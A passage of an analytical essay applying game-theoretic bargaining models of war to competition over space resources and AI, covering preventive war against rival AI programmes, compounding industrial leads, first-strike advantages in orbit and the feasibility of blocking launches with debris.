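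How quickly A learns from the fighting depends on how differently weak and strong opponents fare in battle. Suppose A starts out 60 per cent sure that B is weak, and that a weak B has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in any month, while a strong B never collapses. B has to survive eight months before A's confidence that it is weak falls below 40 per cent, the level below which the safe offer was better in the one-shot example. If weak and strong opponents were equally likely to survive, A would learn nothing from B's survival. Weisiger (2016) notes in *Learning from the Battlefield* that researchers disagree about how far news from the battlefield leads governments to settle.

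A war between automated forces might not last eight months. If the first exchange of untried weapons destroyed one side's ability to resist, the war would end before either side had learned anything useful, much as in Fearon's original model, which treats war as a single gamble. Powell's objection barely applies to such a war, so private information is a more plausible cause of a short war over space than of a long insurgency.

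Even a fast war could end in a settlement if one side was clearly losing after the first day and offered terms, and both governments could stop their machines in time. Fighting far from Earth might also be slow, because spacecraft take months or years to reach the asteroid belt. A war on Earth over who gets to expand into space is the most likely to end before anyone learns from it.

### Not knowing what a rival wants

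Learning more about a rival can also make war more likely. In the usual models of private information, nobody would fight if everybody knew everything, because some deal would always be better for both sides than war. Powell finds this a strange reading of the 1930s. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, partly because they did not know how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly sure that he wanted more than it would ever be willing to give, and it went to war knowing more about his aims than it had when it was making concessions.

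*Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models uncertainty about how much of its rival one side wants to conquer. In the model, fighting does not fully reveal this, even when the two sides can bargain as they fight. That is plausible, since an army that wants one province may begin with the same battles as an army that wants the whole country. Similarly, a rival that started mining Mercury would look much the same whether it wanted a tenth of the Sun's output or all of it.

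A government's aims can change, so rivals could not be sure of its future aims even if it honestly revealed its present ones. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. New leaders may want different things from the old ones, and the same leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. But Patell and Guest also think uncertainty can make reassurance easier. Rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it against them, so a modest increase in their confidence in American restraint might be enough to keep them from attacking.

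## Fast shifts in power and preventive war

Rivals could go to war even if they knew each other's strength and aims perfectly, because strength and aims can change. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, each knows exactly how strong the other is, and both expect B to be much stronger in a year. B can promise A a fair share of the future, but it can't credibly commit to keeping that promise once it is stronger. Because of this commitment problem, A may do better by fighting a preventive war while its chances are still good.

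### How large a fall in strength leads to war

Powell treats the prize as a stream of output instead of a single lump, which suits solar energy well. Suppose the stream yields 100 units a year, and both sides value each year's output 5 per cent less than the previous year's. The stream is worth 2,000 today. A war permanently destroys a fifth of the output, and the winner takes the remaining 80 a year, which is worth 1,600. If each side is equally likely to win, war is worth 800 to A.

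To avoid a war, B can hand over all of this year's output, which is 100. It can also promise A part of the later output, but A can count on only as much as its own strength will secure when the time comes. If A's chance of winning next year is p′, it could then expect 1,600 × p′ from fighting, which is worth 1,520 × p′ today, and a stronger B may see no reason to concede more. Fighting now is worth 800 to A, so A does better by fighting now if 800 is more than 100 + 1,520 × p′, or when p′ is below about 46 per cent. A fall of four points in one year, from 50 per cent to 46, is therefore enough to start a war.

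In general, A fights if (1 − d)(p − δp′) is greater than 1 − δ, where p is A's chance of winning this year, d is the share of output that war destroys, and δ is the weight both sides put on next year's output compared with this year's (0.95 in the example).

The speed of a shift in power matters more than its size. Suppose A's chance of winning a war falls from 50 to 30 per cent over ten years, two points at a time. A could get 800 by fighting in the first year, or wait a year and hold a position worth about 730 in today's terms. B can make up the difference with 70 of this year's 100 units, and it needs slightly less each year after that. If the whole fall happened in one year, A's position a year later would be worth only 456. Even if B gave A all of this year's 100 units, A would have 556, which is 244 less than it could get by fighting. B could only promise to make up the rest later.

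Powell shows that the same logic covers a first-strike advantage, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

### Who keeps the savings from peace

The 46 per cent figure applies if B keeps all the savings from not fighting after the shift. Powell's general condition for war is stricter because it is based on the most that B could credibly promise A, which is everything above B's own war value. Next year B could get 1,600 × (1 − p′) by fighting. If B accepted that amount, A would have 400 + 1,600 × p′, where the extra 400 is the output that a war would have destroyed. On those terms, A starts a war only if its chance of winning drops below about 21 per cent. If the two sides split the savings evenly, the threshold is about 34 per cent.

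So how large a shift in power must be to be dangerous depends heavily on which side can make the other choose between accepting and fighting. In a quiet grab, B can do this, which is worse for A.

A decisive strategic advantage for B would make even the generous version worthless. A can hope to keep some of the savings from peace only because a later war would also hurt B. If B could disarm A without loss, peace would save B nothing, and A could count on only this year's 100 units. Fighting now at even odds would be better for A unless the war destroyed more than 90 per cent of the prize.

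This calculation leaves out the value of lives and the chance that B would be kind. B could leave A all the sunlight that falls on the Earth and barely notice the loss, but A would be relying entirely on B's goodwill.

### When most of the prize lies in the future

So far we have assumed that the stream is worth the same amount each year. If industry is growing fast, almost all of the value lies in later years, but B can hand over only what exists now.

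V is the value today of all later output, measured in multiples of this year's. In the flat example, V is 19. Peace can give A up to 100 units this year, while war gives it an expected 40, so B can offer A a gain of at most 60 today. But if A's strength falls by one point, from 50 to 49 per cent, A loses 0.8 units for every 100 units of later output. If B keeps the savings from peace, that loss outweighs the gain once V exceeds 75.

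Fast growth would raise V far above that. If output doubled every year for ten years and then stayed level, V would be about 13,000, and a fall of 0.006 percentage points would be enough.

The result changes if A keeps the savings from peace. A one-point fall in A's chance of winning would then never bring war in this example, however large V became, because war would still destroy a fifth of everything. For war to occur, A's chance would have to fall by more than 25 points, which is d/(1 − d).

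That protection depends on the damage being lasting. If a war set industry back only three years, the fall would have to exceed 16 points to make war worthwhile for a government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, but only about a third of a point for one that discounts it by 0.1 per cent. Very patient rivals could therefore fight over tiny shifts in power, whichever of them made the offers.

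A government that mainly wanted safety and comfort would value the later output at far less than 13,000 times today's, so B could compensate it much more easily.

### Paying with things that last

B can give A more than one year's output is worth by signing over launch sites, AI chips or shares in its companies, which A would own immediately. In the flat example, where A's chance drops to 30 per cent in a year, B was 244 units short. An asset worth about two and a half years of output would cover the shortfall.

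This works only if A can hold on to the asset after B has become stronger. A launch site on B's territory or a share in a company subject to B's courts is not much better than a promise. Chips in A's own data centres are safer, but they go out of date within a few years.

B may also have too little to hand over. If V is 13,000, a one-point fall costs A about a hundred years of today's output, which is probably far more than B's existing machinery and buildings are worth. Shares in B's companies might be worth enough if investors foresaw the growth, but nearly all of their value would come from profits made after B could refuse to pay them out.

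Assets that help A keep up with B are worth more to A than their price. Suppose B shares enough chips and AI models to give A a 47 per cent chance of winning a war next year instead of 30. B still has to hand over about 86 of this year's 100 units, but A no longer gains by fighting. B ends up with 1,200 in total, rather than the 800 it would expect from a war.

Powell's model takes the shift in power as given, which is a gap in applying it to AI because governments can bargain over what causes the shift. A rising state might agree to slow a programme or share its results because it would lose less that way than by fighting a war. But a technology transfer is hard to reverse. If A used what it received to leap ahead, B would become the side with a reason to attack.

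### Sharing resources also shares out strength

Land, energy and ore are sources of military power, so any division of them affects the next round of bargaining. A concession makes the other side stronger, which lets it demand more later. A state that foresees this might fight rather than make even the first concession.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, tested this reasoning and found it mostly wrong. In his model, two states share a territory, and the share each holds in one period sets its chance of winning a war in the next. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. If the odds of winning change smoothly as territory changes hands, the states never fight.

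The states avoid war because the proposer can always take a slice too small to be worth fighting over. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, a war would do the other state damage worth a tenth of the whole prize, and both discount the future by 5 per cent a year. The proposer then takes half a percentage point of the territory each year. Starting from equal shares, it would need a century to take everything, and its rival would never gain by fighting. If the damage were worth a hundredth of the prize, the process would take a thousand years. The economist Thomas Schelling called such gradual encroachment "salami tactics".

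Whether the slicing stops depends on how much extra territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a small lead in territory makes victory much more likely, the larger state eventually takes everything or nearly everything. If the effect is weak, the slicing ends at a stable division that hardly depends on where the two sides began. For example, if each extra point of territory adds only half a point to the chance of winning, the proposer ends up with 70 per cent of the territory and a 60 per cent chance of victory. Its rival then expects 30 per cent from peace and the same from war, after the costs of war, so it will give up no more.

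Nobody knows how a share of the Sun's energy would translate into a chance of winning a war. A side with 60 per cent of the collectors might have little advantage if swarms are easy to defend. If they are easy to attack, the same lead could grow without a single battle until the other side had nothing, which would still count as peace in Fearon's sense.

The weak point is the assumption that the odds of winning shift smoothly, because a mountain pass or a river can give its owner a sudden advantage. A state may then prefer to fight rather than give it up. Powell's examples of territory that was a source of strength are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump in the odds can cause war between very patient states, because the one-time loss from fighting is negligible compared with an endless future. When Powell assumed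 instead that war destroys a fixed share d of the prize, war became certain only if the jump was at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth.

Powell thinks geography rarely produces jumps that large. Technology might, for example if a certain amount of energy or a new kind of AI let its owner find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons.

### How a lead compounds

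Growth can also shift the odds quickly. If two industries double at the same rate and one starts earlier, the leader's industry is larger by a factor of 2^(lead / doubling time). With a three-month doubling time, a one-year lead is four doublings, which makes the leader's industry sixteen times larger.

The table shows how a one-year lead would affect two rivals that began as equals, assuming A's chance of winning equals its share of their combined industry. The last column uses the thresholds from the flat example, which understate the danger because growth in the prize raises every threshold.

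| Doubling time | B's industry compared with A's | A's share of the total | Does A fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 41% | Only if B keeps nearly all the savings from peace |
| 1 year | 2 times | 33% | If B keeps at least about half the savings |
| 6 months | 4 times | 20% | Even if A keeps all the savings |
| 3 months | 16 times | 6% | Even if A keeps all the savings |

If the doubling time is two years, a little longer than Binder's estimate for an automated economy, rivals may be able to bargain over a one-year lead. If the doubling time is three months, the same lead looks like a reason for war in every version of the model.

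The ratio between the two industries stops growing once both expand at the same rate, and it shrinks when the leader runs out of material. If each side had half of the asteroid belt reserved, B would use up its half first, and A would catch up a year later. But if the material belongs to whoever digs it up, B would have taken about 94 per cent of the belt by the time none was left, and A would never catch up. Davidson left open whether being first in space brings a disproportionate share of the new resources. A lead of a few doublings would be enough to bring one if growth were fast and nobody had agreed on shares.

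Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for taking Mercury apart shows how late such a lead becomes visible. They calculate that the work takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet's mass removed in the last four years. A swarm that grows a thousandfold every five years doubles every six months, so it grows 256-fold in four years, and more than 99 per cent of the material moves in that time.

The power balance changes long before the swarm is complete. The swarm would start to catch more sunlight than the Earth does about fifteen years before completion, when its builders had used less than a billionth of the material. Four years before completion, with 0.4 per cent of the collectors in place, it would catch about nine million times as much as the Earth. A rival that waited until the project looked large would act far too late to prevent the shift.

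Catching up by spending more is also difficult. At that rate, a country that started four years late would need a first set of collectors 256 times as large as the leader's. If the leader had spent $1 billion, the follower would have to spend $256 billion and somehow launch all its collectors at once.

Governments that understand this will not choose to start four years late, so a long lead requires something that stops them, such as missing technology, a shortage of rockets or ignorance of what the leader is doing. Secrecy looks hard to maintain, because machines that can mine an asteroid and copy themselves do not exist yet, and a crash programme to develop them would involve many people and launches. An established asteroid mining company could more easily hide its intentions, since its early work would look much like ordinary business.

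### Outgrowing everybody else

A lead widens even faster if larger economies grow at a higher rate. Davidson explains in a post for Forethought that once machines can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output and better technology. Davidson models this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the overall pace. In this model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and output becomes infinite at a definite date.

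Real economies cannot reach infinite output, but the formula shows how much a lead can widen. If two economies start at 60 and 40 and do not trade, the smaller has only tripled, to 120, when the larger one's output approaches infinity. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at three to two.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded freely with each other. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together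 already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt the leader too. In Davidson's example, every country's output falls to a third when trade stops, but a country that produced more than half of world output still does. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that laggards can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each technology, while its rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, train their own models on the output of the leader's AI, or steal the designs. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model by copying and improving training methods that American companies had developed. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined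 and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

That effort would affect the risk of war as well as the race. Copying slows the shift in power and gives B's rivals a reason to wait. If a government cut them off completely, by extending export controls on chips to every important technology, they would expect their chances to collapse soon. By Powell's rule, they should fight before that happens.

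### Attacking a rival's AI programme

States have faced this choice before. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the Soviet Union, which did not yet have a large nuclear force. He expected that the United States could deter an attack, but worried that paying for this indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. If so, he thought, his government would have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, although it expected the Soviet arsenal to grow. This is evidence that leaders do not act on such calculations mechanically, but the United States did not expect the Soviet Union to become able to disarm it at no cost.

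Artificial superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might give its owner that ability. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build one could provoke an attack. They adopt two assumptions from Americans who want to race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, China or Russia should see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk war to stop it.

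A rival could carry out such an attack with cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think this option makes an attack more likely, because a limited strike seems less dangerous to the side considering it. They call such a strike pre-emptive, but preventive is the better word because its purpose is to prevent a future loss of power.

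They see three ways in which a state could race to superintelligence without much risk of war. Its rivals might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumption that started the race. The state might keep its project secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or its rivals might believe they could win, which requires a close contest. The third case fits Powell's model well, since a government that expects to be level or ahead next year has nothing to gain from a preventive war.

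The argument depends on the advantage arriving suddenly. Katzke and Futerman expect that if AI improved an army gradually, other states would develop their own systems and keep up. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which Patell and Guest doubt is possible. An attacker would need to be confident that it could limit retaliation to a level it could bear, and even a few surviving missiles might exceed that.

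Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest describe two extremes, with Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors expecting an attack and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at RAND thinking one improbable. Hendrycks, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, has described a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter any state from trying to dominate through AI. Rivals would start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, strike data centres. The name deliberately echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

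Powell's model suggests why informed people could disagree so much. Suppose A thinks that B's AI programme might cut A's chance of winning from 50 to 10 per cent within a year, and that nothing else will change. In the flat example, if B keeps the savings from peace, A attacks once it thinks the programme has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. If A keeps the savings, the threshold is 72 per cent. Two analysts who agree about the technology but make modestly different assumptions about later bargaining could therefore reach opposite conclusions, one that war is likely and the other that it is very unlikely.

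They may also mean different things by an attack. In the model, a war settles the division for good, but sabotaging a data centre only delays the shift in power. Suppose A expected its share of a constant yearly output to fall from half to 30 per cent. Delaying the change by a year would save A a fifth of one year's output, after which it would face the same problem again, and few governments would risk a nuclear war for that.

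Delaying a rival helps a government much more if it has an AI programme of its own. If industry doubles every three months, a one-year lead for B would cut A's share of their combined industry to 6 per cent, but sabotage that set B back by a year would leave them level. Close rivals would therefore be most tempted to use sabotage, while a country with no hope of catching up would gain only time. B can make the same calculation and has an equal reason to sabotage A.

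American companies, rather than the government, currently lead in AI, but rivals may not distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A private project could therefore provoke a preventive attack even if the government did not control it or plan to use it.

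### Leaders who expect to lose power at home

A shift in power inside a state can also lead it to start a war. Powell models a government faction that can share the gains of a settlement with its domestic opponents but cannot trust them to share if they take office later. Suppose whichever faction governs keeps 80 per cent of what the state has and gives its opponents the other 20. The faction now in office has a 50 per cent chance of staying there if it makes peace, and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins.

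Suppose the state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting gives its rulers about 40 per cent of the original prize on average. Peace gives them only half of what their state receives, because they may lose office, so they would need a settlement worth 80 per cent of the prize to do as well. The other country will concede no more than 64 per cent, so the two states fight, even though a peaceful deal would be better for both countries.

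Something similar could happen in a race for AI if a leader's hold on office depended on beating a foreign rival. The domestic opposition could prevent the war by guaranteeing the rulers a large enough share after they lost office, and both factions would gain from that. But once in power, the opposition would have no reason to honor the guarantee.

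## First strikes, defence and access to space

The shifts in power discussed so far take months or years. A surprise attack can cause one within minutes by destroying much of a rival's force before the rival can use it. A side that attacks to gain this advantage starts a pre-emptive war, whereas a preventive war comes from the fear of being weaker later. Pre-emptive war can break out even between rivals who are equally strong, know it and expect to stay that way.

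### When striking first removes every bargain

Suppose A and B are equally strong, the prize is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. Whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 65 − 10 = 55 from attacking first, and will accept no less than that in a deal. Together they need at least 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

This is a commitment problem. If neither side knew who would strike first, each would expect only 40 from a war, so both would prefer an even split. But after they agree to one, each can still get 55 by striking first, and neither can prove that it won't. Fearon compared such rivals to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

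In general, no bargain exists if a side's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it strikes second by more than the two sides' combined costs. In the example, the gap is 65 − 35 = 30 points and the costs add up to 20. The same rule applies when the sides are unequal. If A wins 75 per cent of the time when it attacks first and 50 per cent when B does, the gap is 25 points. A then demands 65 and B demands 40, which is more than the 100 available.

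Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces that survive a surprise attack. An attack that destroys a third of the rival's force before it can reply then gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of winning, which is the point at which the last bargain disappears. If robots did the fighting and a war cost each side only 1, destroying about 4 per cent of the rival's force would be enough to eliminate the last bargain.

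A smaller advantage leaves some room for a deal but makes it fragile. If the first to attack wins 58 per cent of the time, each side accepts anything above 48, so an even split works as long as both expect it to last. But a side that waits and is attacked expects only 42 − 10 = 32. A therefore does better by attacking once it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that B is about to. A false alarm could create that belief. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, recalls that in November 1979 American warning systems falsely showed a Soviet missile attack after someone used an exercise tape by mistake.

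### Satellites near Earth

Goodman, an officer in the US Space Force, argues that attackers have an unusually large and growing advantage in space. Much of his evidence compares the cost of satellites with the cost of attacking them. A new GPS navigation satellite costs about $497 million, and the system needs at least 24 of them, or $11.9 billion worth. In one experiment, a $420 radio jammed the GPS signal to a drone at close range, and Goodman thinks amplifiers for useful distances would typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million shooting down one of its own failed satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. Goodman also expects better manoeuvring in orbit to help attackers, who have to move, and better tracking to leave satellites unable to hide.

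These figures compare the price of a weapon with the price of its target, but the balance between attack and defence depends on the cost of protecting the target or managing without it, which can be much less than the target's price. A jammer, for instance, blocks GPS in one region without harming the satellites.

Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, agrees that a single satellite is nearly impossible to defend. It follows a predictable orbit, its technology is already old at launch, and every kilogram of protection leaves less for the equipment it needs to do its job. But armies mainly use satellites to send and gather information, and an operator can move a signal to another satellite in moments. Townsend therefore judges the balance between attack and defence to be roughly neutral for a constellation, depending on its size and how easily its owner can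 replace losses, and slightly in favour of defence for a country's overall access to space.

The number of active satellites has since grown, which helps Townsend's case. Townsend counted 2,218 in December 2019, and by 2025 there were more than 11,000, according to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). Goodman answers that technical limits prevent the Space Force from moving every mission to large fleets of small satellites.

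Missile-warning satellites are the clearest example. They are few and expensive, and no commercial system can replace them. Townsend thinks their link to nuclear deterrence protects them, because attacking them could look like the start of a nuclear war. But the United States also uses them to watch ordinary battlefields, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them in a limited war.

Striking first gives an advantage when it destroys the weapons that the victim would have used to reply. Cheap attacks alone do not create that advantage. If A can wreck B's satellites and B can do the same to A an hour later, A gains little by going first. Townsend sees the danger of a first strike in weapons that fire from orbit at the ground, which no state had deployed when he wrote. They could match the effects of nuclear weapons without the fallout and leave the defender very little time to react. But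 each launch platform would be easy to destroy, so in a crisis both sides would feel pressure to use these weapons before losing them.

### Whether settlements would fight

The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects the danger to grow once people live in several places in space. In his book *Dark Skies* (2020), he concludes that humanity should not settle space for at least several centuries. *Not so dark skies*, a critical review in The Space Review, lists the six threats he sees: wars between worlds, deliberate asteroid strikes, the collapse of arms treaties, a totalitarian world government that Earth might set up to protect itself, new human species with little concern for the old one, and threats that nobody can foresee.

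In the *Nautilus* article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres, a philosopher who drew on Deudney's ideas, describes one route to war. Settlers in different environments would change, partly by evolution but mostly by altering their own bodies and brains, until they could hardly understand one another. Some might doubt that the others were conscious. Neighbours who distrust each other arm themselves, and each sees the other's defences as possible preparations for an attack. Political scientists call this spiral the security dilemma.

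On Earth, a government can stop the spiral between citizens because its police arrive in time. Torres thinks no government could do this across interstellar distances, since even a message to the planet Gliese 581 d would take about 20 years. Torres also thinks deterrence would fail, because with billions of species a victim might never learn who had attacked it, and new weapons might leave it unable to retaliate. A species could then have reason to strike first merely because another might attack it someday.

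*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, objects that the argument shows, at most, that nobody could rule out such a war, which is much weaker than showing that the war is likely. It adds that colonies that share no resources and seldom hear from each other have little to fight about.

Ćirković objects in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that signals within the solar system take only minutes or hours, a trivial delay compared with those that ancient empires coped with. Torres's argument about distance is therefore weaker for Mars than for distant galaxies. An attacker would also be easier to identify among a handful of rivals than among billions of species.

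This objection does not remove the security dilemma, because distrust alone is enough to create it. However, the point about isolation does not apply to the solar system, where every rival would depend on the same Sun and one side's collectors could shade another's.

The reviewer in The Space Review thinks that plentiful energy and materials would make wars over resources obsolete and that people living in fragile settlements would be careful. The first claim holds only for rivals who want some fixed amount. An industry that doubles every year will use up any supply, and a government that cares about being ahead will always want more than its rivals have. Fragility makes war more destructive, which widens the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, but it also makes a surprise attack more effective. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a settlement could still retaliate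 after losing its homes and factories.

A young colony would probably not start a war. Another Nautilus article describes any settlement on Mars as too fragile to start one until people have made the planet habitable. It also suggests that a war in space might consist mostly of cutting off supplies, bombing cargo ships and jamming radio signals until one side gave up.

### Asteroids as weapons

Deliberate asteroid strikes play a part in four of Deudney's six threats. Any machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised this danger in the 1990s. By Deudney's figures, the impact that killed the dinosaurs released 100 million megatons, nearly eight thousand times as much as all nuclear weapons since 1945 combined.

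*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB stands for "small solar system body"), from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argues that an asteroid would be a poor weapon because hitting Earth is much harder than missing it. If an asteroid is due to pass 7.5 million kilometres away, an attacker has to shift its path by that distance. A defender has to shift it by at most about one Earth radius, 6,400 kilometres, which is over a thousand times less. With ten years' notice, a defender could do this by changing the asteroid's speed by about two centimetres per second.

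Asteroids are also slow weapons. A RAND study quoted by Founders Pledge found that an attacker could routinely find a suitable one within a month or two, but would then need months more to bring it to its target. By then the dispute might have changed completely. An asteroid is nearly useless for a first strike, because the victim would have months to deflect it or retaliate.

Deudney thinks the risk would rise after settlement, when mining companies might routinely move asteroids and people living elsewhere could devastate Earth without harming themselves. The Space Review's critic doubts that mining would teach anyone to aim asteroids, since a company would more likely take its factory to the asteroid and ship only the refined metal. Founders Pledge accepts that settlers might be more willing to destroy Earth, but finds it equally plausible that Earth would stay politically divided and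 that settlers would want to defeat some of its countries while keeping the planet's resources intact.

Its most persuasive point is that an industry able to redirect large asteroids would have better weapons. A swarm of solar collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light and turned a tenth of that into beams could deliver, in about eleven seconds, as much energy as the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The beams would travel at the speed of light, and their owner could have built the equipment originally to send power to its own factories.

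### Why distance protects galaxies better than planets

The case for defence is strongest over enormous distances. In a November 2025 analysis, described by the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations 2.5 million light-years apart, each using the resources of its whole galaxy. Millidge concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a well-prepared defender.

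Beams would arrive without warning, but the attacker would be aiming at positions five million years out of date, because light from the targets takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker and the beam takes as long to reach them. A defender spread across billions of habitats on randomly changing orbits would be almost impossible to hit. Projectiles travelling near the speed of light could correct their course on the way, but defenders would have time to detect them and would only have to nudge them aside. Invading ships would reveal themselves when they braked, because their exhaust would point straight at the defenders. The attacker would lose more than it could gain, so Millidge expects war only if the attacker is driven by something like ideological hatred or the victim is unprepared.

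Ćirković reaches a similar conclusion about interstellar wars. Defenders would know the territory, have their supplies nearby and be able to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The attacker could also take one of the billions of undefended stars instead.

Little of this applies to rivals around one Sun, who have no second star to take. Light takes about 1,000 seconds to travel from Earth's distance to the Sun and back. In that time, a collector several kilometres wide that accelerated at a millimetre per second squared would move only half a kilometre from its expected position, too little to dodge a beam. Collectors also follow predictable orbits, which makes them the easiest kind of target in Millidge's analysis. Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly balanced over shorter distances and that a young civilisation is highly vulnerable to a first strike. That vulnerability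 would apply to rivals building their first factories in space.

A large swarm might still survive a first strike because it has so much material to heat. Heating a square metre of the 2.7-kilogram collectors by a thousand degrees takes roughly 2.7 megajoules. If two equal swarms each turned a tenth of their sunlight into beams, one would need about 45 minutes to heat all of the other's collectors this much. Light crosses a swarm of that radius in at most six minutes, so a target that fired back automatically would lose about a seventh of its collectors before its own beams began to land. This is less than the third that would rule out a bargain in the earlier example.

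But that rough estimate assumes that the weapons are as widely spread as the collectors. If a few hundred stations emitted all the beams, an attacker could target them and disarm its rival within seconds. Planets cannot dodge or spread out, and a government on Earth without its own swarm could not retaliate against a swarm that attacked it.

### Closing the way off Earth

A leader might avoid fighting over space by stopping everyone else from getting there, for example by filling the orbits around Earth with debris. In the Forethought note, Moorhouse estimates a rocket's risk by multiplying the density of dangerous fragments by the rocket's cross-section, its speed relative to them and the time it spends among them. For a rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres that spends about 500 seconds in the crowded region, today's debris would cause one lethal collision in about two million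 launches. Satellites run a much higher risk because they stay in orbit for years.

More satellites could cause Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse thinks this is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion if operators ignore disposal rules and do not get much better at avoiding or removing debris. Even in a bad case, with 500,000 times today's danger, a rocket would suffer an average of only 0.25 lethal collisions per launch. About 78 per cent of launches would get through, raising the cost per successful launch by roughly 28 per cent, not counting lost cargo.

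But a rocket's chance of getting through the debris falls exponentially as the expected number of lethal collisions rises. Moorhouse estimates that around a million tons of debris, all in the most dangerous sizes and orbits, would make unshielded launches unworkable. That is nearly seventy times the mass of everything people now have in orbit. By Moorhouse's formula, that much debris would cause an average of about seven lethal collisions per launch, and only roughly one rocket in a thousand would escape.

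Someone could block launches with less material by releasing grains a millimetre across, the worst size for a rocket. An average of ten hits per launch would require about 58,000 tonnes of grains, and a hundred would require 580,000. (The note gives figures ten times lower because of a slip in converting kilograms to tons.) At today's price of around $1,000 per kilogram, putting the smaller amount into orbit would cost $58 billion and take nearly 400 Starship flights. If launch prices fell to 2 per cent of their present level over fifteen years, as Moorhouse projects, the cost would be a little over $1 billion. Both estimates assume that every hit is fatal, and Moorhouse expects the amount actually needed to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger.

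Shielding should help the escaping rockets more than extra debris helps the side trying to stop them. The International Space Station already has Whipple shields, in which a thin outer sheet shatters a fragment so that the wall behind only has to stop a spread-out cloud. With such a shield, a wall less than a centimetre thick could stop a one-centimetre fragment at 10 kilometres per second, and rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If shields stopped 99 of every 100 lethal hits, the expected number per rocket would fall from 100 to one, and 37 per cent of rockets would get through. Debris that passed through the outer sheet without shattering would be much harder to stop. A rocket the size of a Falcon 9, whose two main stages weigh about 30 tonnes empty, would need about 75 tonnes of aluminium.

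A country trying to preserve its lead by blocking access to space with debris would also face a problem of timing. It could send self-sustaining machines to the Moon before releasing the debris from Earth, but its rivals could attack its launch sites or hurry their own machines into space before the debris blocked the way. Moorhouse points out that a country strong enough to defeat all its rivals would not need the debris. A country that did use debris would have to keep adding more, because air resistance removes millimetre-sized grains from orbits 500 kilometres up within days to months.

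Rivals would find it harder to prevent the release of debris, such as sand, from a base on the Moon. Escaping the Moon takes about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 32 to reach low orbit from Earth. But anything thrown from the Moon must brake to settle into a low Earth orbit. Braking through repeated passes in the upper atmosphere would take three to six months and would probably lose nearly all the sand. Using vehicles that could brake themselves would limit how much the base could deliver.

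Moorhouse did not examine simpler methods, such as shooting down rockets as they climb, but thinks they could be far more effective. Debris may be more dangerous for its effect on satellites than for its effect on launches. If it destroyed the satellites that watch for missiles and check that states obey arms treaties, a nuclear first strike could look more attractive.

### The permanent cost of staying armed

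Rivals can make a first strike less rewarding by scattering their weapons, building spare factories and guarding against surprise, but they must pay for these measures every year. Powell notes that this burden can make war look better than peace, as it did for the rivals who each spent 12 out of a prize worth 100 on arms.

When the prize is a yearly stream of output, a government gains more from war than from armed peace whenever arms take a larger share of that output than war would destroy. If the damage lasts, arms spending would have to be high for war to be the better choice. But a war that set industry back three years would reduce the prize's value to a very patient government by only about 0.3 per cent. If it ignored the deaths, such a government could prefer war to military spending far below the current US level.

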